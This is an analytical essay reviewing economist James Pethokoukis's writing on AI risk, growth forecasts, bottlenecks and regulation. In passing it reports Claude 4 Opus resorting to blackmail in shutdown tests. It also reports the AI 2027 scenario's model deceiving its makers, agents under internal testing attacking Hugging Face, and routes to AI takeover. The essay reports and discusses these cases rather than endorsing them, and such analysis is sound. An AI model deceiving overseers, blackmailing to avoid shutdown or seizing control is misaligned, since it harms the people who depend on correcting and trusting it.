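Besides objecting that AI does not want anything, Pethokoukis said in March 2025 that this paper's conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove. He also said the paper is too dismissive of dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, which AI might help to reduce.

He is right about the assumptions. Lowering risk aversion from 2 to 1 raises the acceptable risk from about 0.001 per cent to 45 per cent. Even at 2, the low figure depends on how much better than death present life is assumed to be. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. Jones uses what Americans pay to reduce their own risk of dying to value a year of life at about six years' consumption. Putting his value into Growiec and Prettner's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8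 per cent.

The spending result changes much less. With the same substitution, the planner would still give up about 80 per cent of consumption, compared with 87.5 per cent before. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this imagined economy grows by 30 per cent a year, which would make up even the 87.5 per cent cut in about seven years. These figures are not a budget for the present economy, but they suggest that uncertainty about the assumptions is a better argument against a confident ban than against spending much more on safety.

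The complaint about other risks is weaker, judging by figures Pethokoukis himself had quoted. AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of Ord's one-in-six estimate, so if AI eliminated every other danger, it would remove about 7 points of risk but add 10. The forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the total at 9 per cent and AI's part at 8, so AI could remove only about one point. Someone who thinks AI is much safer will reach the opposite conclusion, but that conclusion rests on the low estimate of AI risk, and the other dangers add little to the case. Growiec and Prettner also point out that AI could make some of the other dangers worse, for example by designing pathogens.

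Pethokoukis supported more action on AI safety than his criticism suggests. He thought the paper helped the case for spending "some" more on safety research, and that a federally funded "moonshot" might be warranted. Otherwise, he advised proceeding carefully and adjusting along the way. He also reported on a later paper in which Jones recommends spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on AI safety, and ideally perhaps 16 per cent. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of $50 million for worldwide spending in 2020, so "some" more could mean very different amounts.

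### The paradox of p(doom)

In September 2025 Pethokoukis argued that loud predictions of extinction may discourage people from investing in its prevention. He called this the paradox of p(doom). If people think the world is likely to end anyway, they have less reason to save, build or make sacrifices for later generations.

This has some support in economic theory. Growiec and Prettner note that a constant risk of extinction works like a higher discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future benefits. If the discount rate is 2 per cent and wellbeing is worth a steady 1 a year, the future is worth 1/(0.02 + hazard), where the hazard is the annual risk of extinction. At a hazard of 0.2 per cent, lowering it by a tenth of a percentage point adds about 2.2 to that value. At a hazard of 5 per cent, the same reduction adds only about 0.2, because something else will probably cause extinction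 anyway.

But the result reverses if prevention can remove the whole danger. Removing it is worth about 4.5 at the lower hazard and nearly 36 at the higher one. The paradox therefore applies to small improvements in a very dangerous world, but not to a solution to the main problem, which is what most alignment researchers are trying to find.

None of this is evidence about how people react to warnings. Such evidence would have to compare alarmed people with similar but calmer people, to see whether the alarmed ones spend less on prevention or support less of it. The theory includes no such comparison. Some of the people closest to the technology have recently supported more prevention, though people who sign open letters are hardly typical.

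### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him.

In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established firms would use the rules to protect themselves.

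Pethokoukis does not seem to have replied to the letter or the plan, and his most closely related writings predate both. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Vice President Vance, he opposed making companies seek official approval and preferred disclosure (Pethokoukis, 2026, *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*). Two weeks before the July letter, he doubted the economics behind AI 2040, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, and therefore its policy recommendations (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Superintelligence soon*).

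He would presumably object to the power to block training, since it amounts to requiring permission. His arguments from 2023 apply less well to the rest of the plan, because the wait has a fixed length, although it would recur, and it applies to one dangerous step while other research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for such measures if they are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. In their simulation, even a 90-day halt to all technology would lower the chance of survival by less than 0.02 points, so by that measure the wait would be worthwhile if it made the next model even very slightly safer. The worry about China is harder to answer, since a US law would not slow Chinese companies.

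## How near he thinks the danger is, and which risks he grants

Pethokoukis has not settled on when superintelligence might arrive. In May 2025, in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, he thought the moment to choose between racing and pausing might be two years away, or ten, or in the next century. That November, in *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, he allowed that human-level AI might not be possible "this century or ever". By July 2026 he was telling readers that AGI and superintelligence could come "sooner rather than later".

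Later that month, Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, described two camps. Economists at banks, government institutions and think tanks on the US east coast mostly expect AI to be the next important technology after computers and the internet. He calls their view the Acela Corridor Consensus, after the train that links their cities. People in the other camp, the San Francisco Consensus, expect superintelligence fairly soon, for good or ill. Pethokoukis places himself in the first camp and says he constantly looks for evidence that it is too cautious.

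### AI 2027 and AI 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, an American company uses AI to automate its own research. By October 2027 its best model is deceiving its makers and planning to make its successor like itself, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop. If they press on, a superintelligence eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. If they slow down, humans keep control, but that control rests with a small committee that might use loyal AI systems to rule as dictators.

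Pethokoukis took the AI 2027 scenario fairly seriously. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had unnerved him a little, because in tests it resorted to blackmail when faced with a fictional shutdown. He asked ChatGPT and Claude where the new model belonged on the scenario's timeline, and both put it between September 2025 and early 2026, though their answers are weak evidence. He thought governments should think hard about such scenarios, as they had once wargamed nuclear confrontation.

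In July 2026 he was much harder on the sequel, AI 2040. It favors Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions and so delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, researchers would spend the intervening decade on alignment while the economy roughly doubled every year.

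Pethokoukis objects to the growth figures, which he gives in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* as 50 per cent in 2032 and an average of 100 per cent through 2037, with employment falling to 12 per cent. If the average covers the five years after 2032, the economy would be 48 times as large at the end of 2037 as at the end of 2031. At 2 per cent a year, that much growth takes nearly two centuries. He thinks real-world constraints make such growth impossible, and that the public would certainly revolt. He points out that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. Adapting a legal maxim about lying witnesses, he suggests that readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if it depends on one absurd premise.

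The growth figures are extraordinary and reasonable to doubt, but not obviously impossible. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers and then runs machines that build more machines. Such an economy doubles in a year if its robots and factories can make a full set of copies of themselves in that time.

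Pethokoukis was also friendlier to such ideas three years earlier. In *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?* (Pethokoukis 2023), he welcomed a study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that rated growth of over 30 per cent a year "about as likely as not" this century. Investment can add AI workers faster than it can add people, and their output pays for still more AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model, growth exceeds 30 per cent if an AI system can do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and society invests at least a fifth of its output. His summary listed regulation, physical bottlenecks and gradual adoption among the obstacles, and described most of them as surmountable taken one at a time. He now thinks much the same obstacles are enough to reject AI 2040. The two positions are compatible, since 100 per cent growth within about a decade is a far bolder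 forecast than 30 per cent at some point this century.

The rule about absurd premises is harder to defend. A forecaster who overestimates growth may still be right about alignment, so the error doesn't discredit him the way a lie discredits a witness. Pethokoukis reasons that if superintelligence implies enormous growth, and enormous growth cannot happen, something in the story must be wrong. Since he grants the technology, the natural conclusion is that superintelligence might arrive without enormous growth. Kokotajlo wants a deal because nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that reason would be just as strong without the growth. The objection does count against Plan A as a pitch to voters, because the plan promises great abundance during the wait.

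### Why the economy may change slowly

Pethokoukis set out the constraints in *AI anxiety*, published in Faster, Please! in February 2026. He was responding to a viral essay by Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, that compared the current moment to the early days of Covid.

He starts with the productivity J-curve, the pattern in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. If a firm takes five of its hundred workers off production to clean up its data and redesign everyone's jobs, it produces about 5 per cent less with the same payroll. Official statistics mostly leave out the value of what the five are building, so measured productivity falls at first, and the gains show up only once the new arrangements work. That can take decades, as it did when factories reorganised around electric motors.

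Two of his other points concern what people do with their gains. The first is that richer societies often choose shorter hours and earlier retirement, as the economist Dietrich Vollrath has observed, so life can improve much faster than output. The second is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in Mozart's day, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so the performance becomes more expensive relative to other things. As AI makes some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still needs human time, such as health care and teaching, and those sectors weigh more heavily in the average.

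The last point comes from Charles Jones, whose work on acceptable extinction risk Pethokoukis had cited a year earlier. When production needs many complementary steps, the slowest one limits the whole. Imagine a drug that takes ten years to develop, with three years of laboratory research and seven of trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the drug takes 7.3 years. If AI makes the research instantaneous, it still takes seven. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k,

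overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The brake is strong while AI leaves much of the work untouched, and it weakens quickly as the last slow tasks disappear. People who expect rapid change think AGI would remove most of those tasks, since by definition it can do nearly all intellectual work. But it would not remove all of them, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the people or machines running it.

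The economic data so far mostly favour Pethokoukis. In February, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* instead attributes the productivity gains to firms shedding workers they had hoarded in 2020 and 2021. In August, Syverson (2026), who named the J-curve in a paper with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, compared sectors of the economy. Those that had adopted more AI by 2025 saw a larger pickup in productivity growth, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

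### AI that improves AI

Several of these brakes may not apply to AI research itself. A company can use AI to improve its own models without finding customers for the improved version, getting a regulator's approval, retraining hospital staff or rebuilding a factory. In Faster, Please!'s *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, Tom Davidson described this kind of loop to Pethokoukis and called it a software intelligence explosion. According to Personal Learnings, an online index with machine-generated summaries of the newsletter, Davidson gave even odds that an AI company's research would be fully automated within a decade.

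Such a loop speeds up or fades depending on how hard further improvements are to find. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the software's efficiency, each round gives the company enough extra artificial researchers to finish the next round sooner. If it less than doubles efficiency, each round takes longer than the last. Jones's bottleneck can also slow the loop, because researchers have to test their ideas and large experiments use a lot of computing power. If experiments make up a tenth of the work and AI cannot speed them up, the table's limit of ten applies, though a tenfold acceleration would still fit ten years of progress into one.

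Pethokoukis took up the subject himself in May 2026 in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (Pethokoukis, 2026), which describes agents that run experiments, fix models and optimise chips with little supervision, and a loop in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. The subtitle calls the evidence for self-improvement "real" and the bottlenecks real as well. According to Personal Learnings, one of his examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which transformed its field while drug development remained slow. That shows why medicine may be slow to benefit, but it is much weaker evidence that AI companies will be, because they don't need a clinical trial before using a better model in their own research.

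### Danger does not wait for adoption

Slow adoption is more reassuring about sudden mass unemployment than about catastrophe, because a system can do harm before many people use it. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which argues at least as strongly as Pethokoukis does that deployment will be slow, acknowledges that this argument applies more to industry than to how fast models improve themselves. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Demis Hassabis, made a similar distinction when Pethokoukis asked him in July 2026 why economists were so sceptical. Mallaby thought the technology's frontier was moving extremely fast but that companies would take a while to make use of it.

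Yudkowsky has put the point more starkly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. This could happen because governments can delay the sale of the cars, while a catastrophe would not need their approval.

Measures of AI's ability have risen faster than productivity. *The pause before the gale*, published in Faster, Please! in February 2026, cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. By May, according to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis was reporting that the length had grown from seconds to more than 12 hours.

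Claude Mythos shows that a model can be dangerous before many businesses use it. According to the Civitas Institute, Britain's AI Security Institute found that an attacker with little skill could use Mythos or a similar OpenAI model to carry out extensive cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld general access because of what such attackers might do, so a survey of business adoption would have found almost nobody using either model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones months in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested inside OpenAI, so adoption figures didn't include them either.

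Still, bottlenecks slow some kinds of harm as well. Stealing a password takes only a computer, but making a pathogen takes a laboratory, materials and skilled people. To outlive humanity, an AI system would also need power stations that run without people. Anyone who claims that AI could kill everyone therefore has to explain how it would get past such obstacles.

### The extinction routes he takes seriously

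Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, tried to do that in 2025. One of them explained in Scientific American that the team began as sceptics and asked only whether AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate climate change.

The team found nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction, since even the whole world's arsenal would probably leave survivors. It could not determine whether the risk from pathogens was likely but wrote, in words quoted by The Sociable, "we cannot rule out the possibility". In the climate scenario, AI secretly makes and stockpiles greenhouse gases, then releases enough to overheat the planet. If an AI system killed most people, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down.

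Pethokoukis discussed the study in a July 2025 essay, "3 ways that AI could kill us all". According to Personal Learnings, he found the scenarios implausible but not impossible, and wanted governments to take them seriously without giving up light regulation. He also highlighted RAND's point that extinction would require determined intent, human or machine. In March he had borrowed Andreessen's argument that AI doesn't want anything, but even if that were true, a person who wanted a catastrophe could supply the intent.

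RAND's test was also narrow. It left out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, which are existential catastrophes too. An AI system with that much power would not need to kill anyone quickly and could take its time building whatever it needed to run without human help.

Pethokoukis has conceded more about control than his March essay suggests. Ten weeks later, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a proven method for aligning an agent smarter than people, "especially one that might be motivated to resist control". He supported research on the problem, including with public money. It is hard to see how both essays can be right, because if the idea of machines resisting their makers is a category error, the public has no reason to fund this research. The later essay fits the evidence better, which by then included the blackmail tests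 he had just described.

He still opposed a pre-emptive pause on AI. He wanted faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors, federal rules that override state rules, and regulation of particular uses of AI rather than limits on how companies train it.

### Talking to China, and a silence in Washington

In May 2025, Pethokoukis proposed that America should already be talking with China about what each side would do once AGI arrived. He thought the slowdown described in AI 2027 would be hard to achieve because both countries had strong reasons to keep racing. He quoted an interview in which Vice President Vance made a similar point. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

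Pethokoukis drew his argument from the Cold War. Nikita Khrushchev could not sleep for several days after his first nuclear briefing in 1953, and American presidents were frightened too, but the two sides still misjudged each other. James Schlesinger, a strategist at RAND, criticised American analysts for assuming that Soviet planners thought as they did. The analysts expected a huge force of long-range missiles and bombers, but Soviet planners, who remembered the German invasion of 1941, had put more into shorter-range weapons aimed at Europe.

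The parallel supports talking early, before either side has to guess under pressure whether the other is about to gain a decisive lead. Talks might make a later agreement possible, though they would not by themselves make either country's AI controllable. They also have very little downside, even for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away.

In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from July 2025, Pethokoukis (2025) praised the White House's AI Action Plan for emphasising building and innovation, and agreed that comprehensive regulation was the wrong approach. But he called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and worried that this left the country exposed to machines that could outthink their creators and act against their wishes. He wrote that the chance of this was "likely not zero" and that people should talk about it. He mentioned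 other writers' proposals for tighter control of computing power, oversight of data centres, rigorous alignment testing and monitoring of the most advanced models. Without endorsing any of them outright, he asked what the Trump administration's version would look like.

### A report card or a permission slip

In the spring of 2026, Mythos led Vance to summon the heads of the AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves, as Pethokoukis recounted on 8 May. The administration also began to consider requiring government approval for advanced models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Pethokoukis commented, "Yikes."

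His alternative is the report card of the essay's title, which Personal Learnings summarises as requiring AI companies to publicly disclose their safety practices and have them independently verified. He argues that existing law already covers most uses of AI, and that an approval system would protect the largest companies from competition. The White House soon retreated anyway. In late May Trump declined to sign an order on frontier AI, which the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026) applauded. Congressman Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who wanted Congress to act, complained of a "whiplash-inducing" approach in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026).

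The report card is close to what Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, had recommended to Pethokoukis in September 2025. According to Personal Learnings, Brundage called the choice between doomers and boomers false because society was neglecting both inexpensive precautions and valuable uses of AI. He wanted transparency, third-party audits, better security for critical infrastructure, and rules that grow stricter as models become more capable. He praised California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. That law was in force by the time of Pethokoukis's essay, so independent verification is the more demanding part of his proposal.

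A bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would go further. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports it, compares the bill's tests to crash tests for cars and says they do more than check whether a company kept its word. A federal body would help set the acceptable level of risk, and verifiers would report to it at least twice a year. If the verifiers found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could go to court.

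The difference matters most when a company gets a bad grade. Disclosure works well when the people who read it can protect themselves, as diners can by avoiding a dirty restaurant. But Miller complained that most of the people AI endangers are outsiders. A customer who wants good software may also still buy it from a company with poor safety practices. Legislators and courts could still treat a bad report card as a warning, but somebody would need the power to act on it.

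Besides adding the cost and delay that worry Pethokoukis, an FDA-style check before a product's release can miss dangers that arise during internal testing. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test inside the company. A report card that covered internal models might catch more of that danger than an approval system that left them out.

Neither would bind a foreign government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) addresses that problem with a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, discussed with Pethokoukis in May 2025. If one state tries to gain total dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage discourages the attempt. The paper also proposes controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists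 and other rogue actors.

This kind of deterrence could restrain a government that American disclosure laws can't reach, but only if each side can see what the other is building and judge correctly when it has gone too far. A mistake could start the war the threat was meant to prevent. The talks with China that Pethokoukis suggests would help, since the two governments could tell each other in advance which projects they would regard as a bid for dominance.
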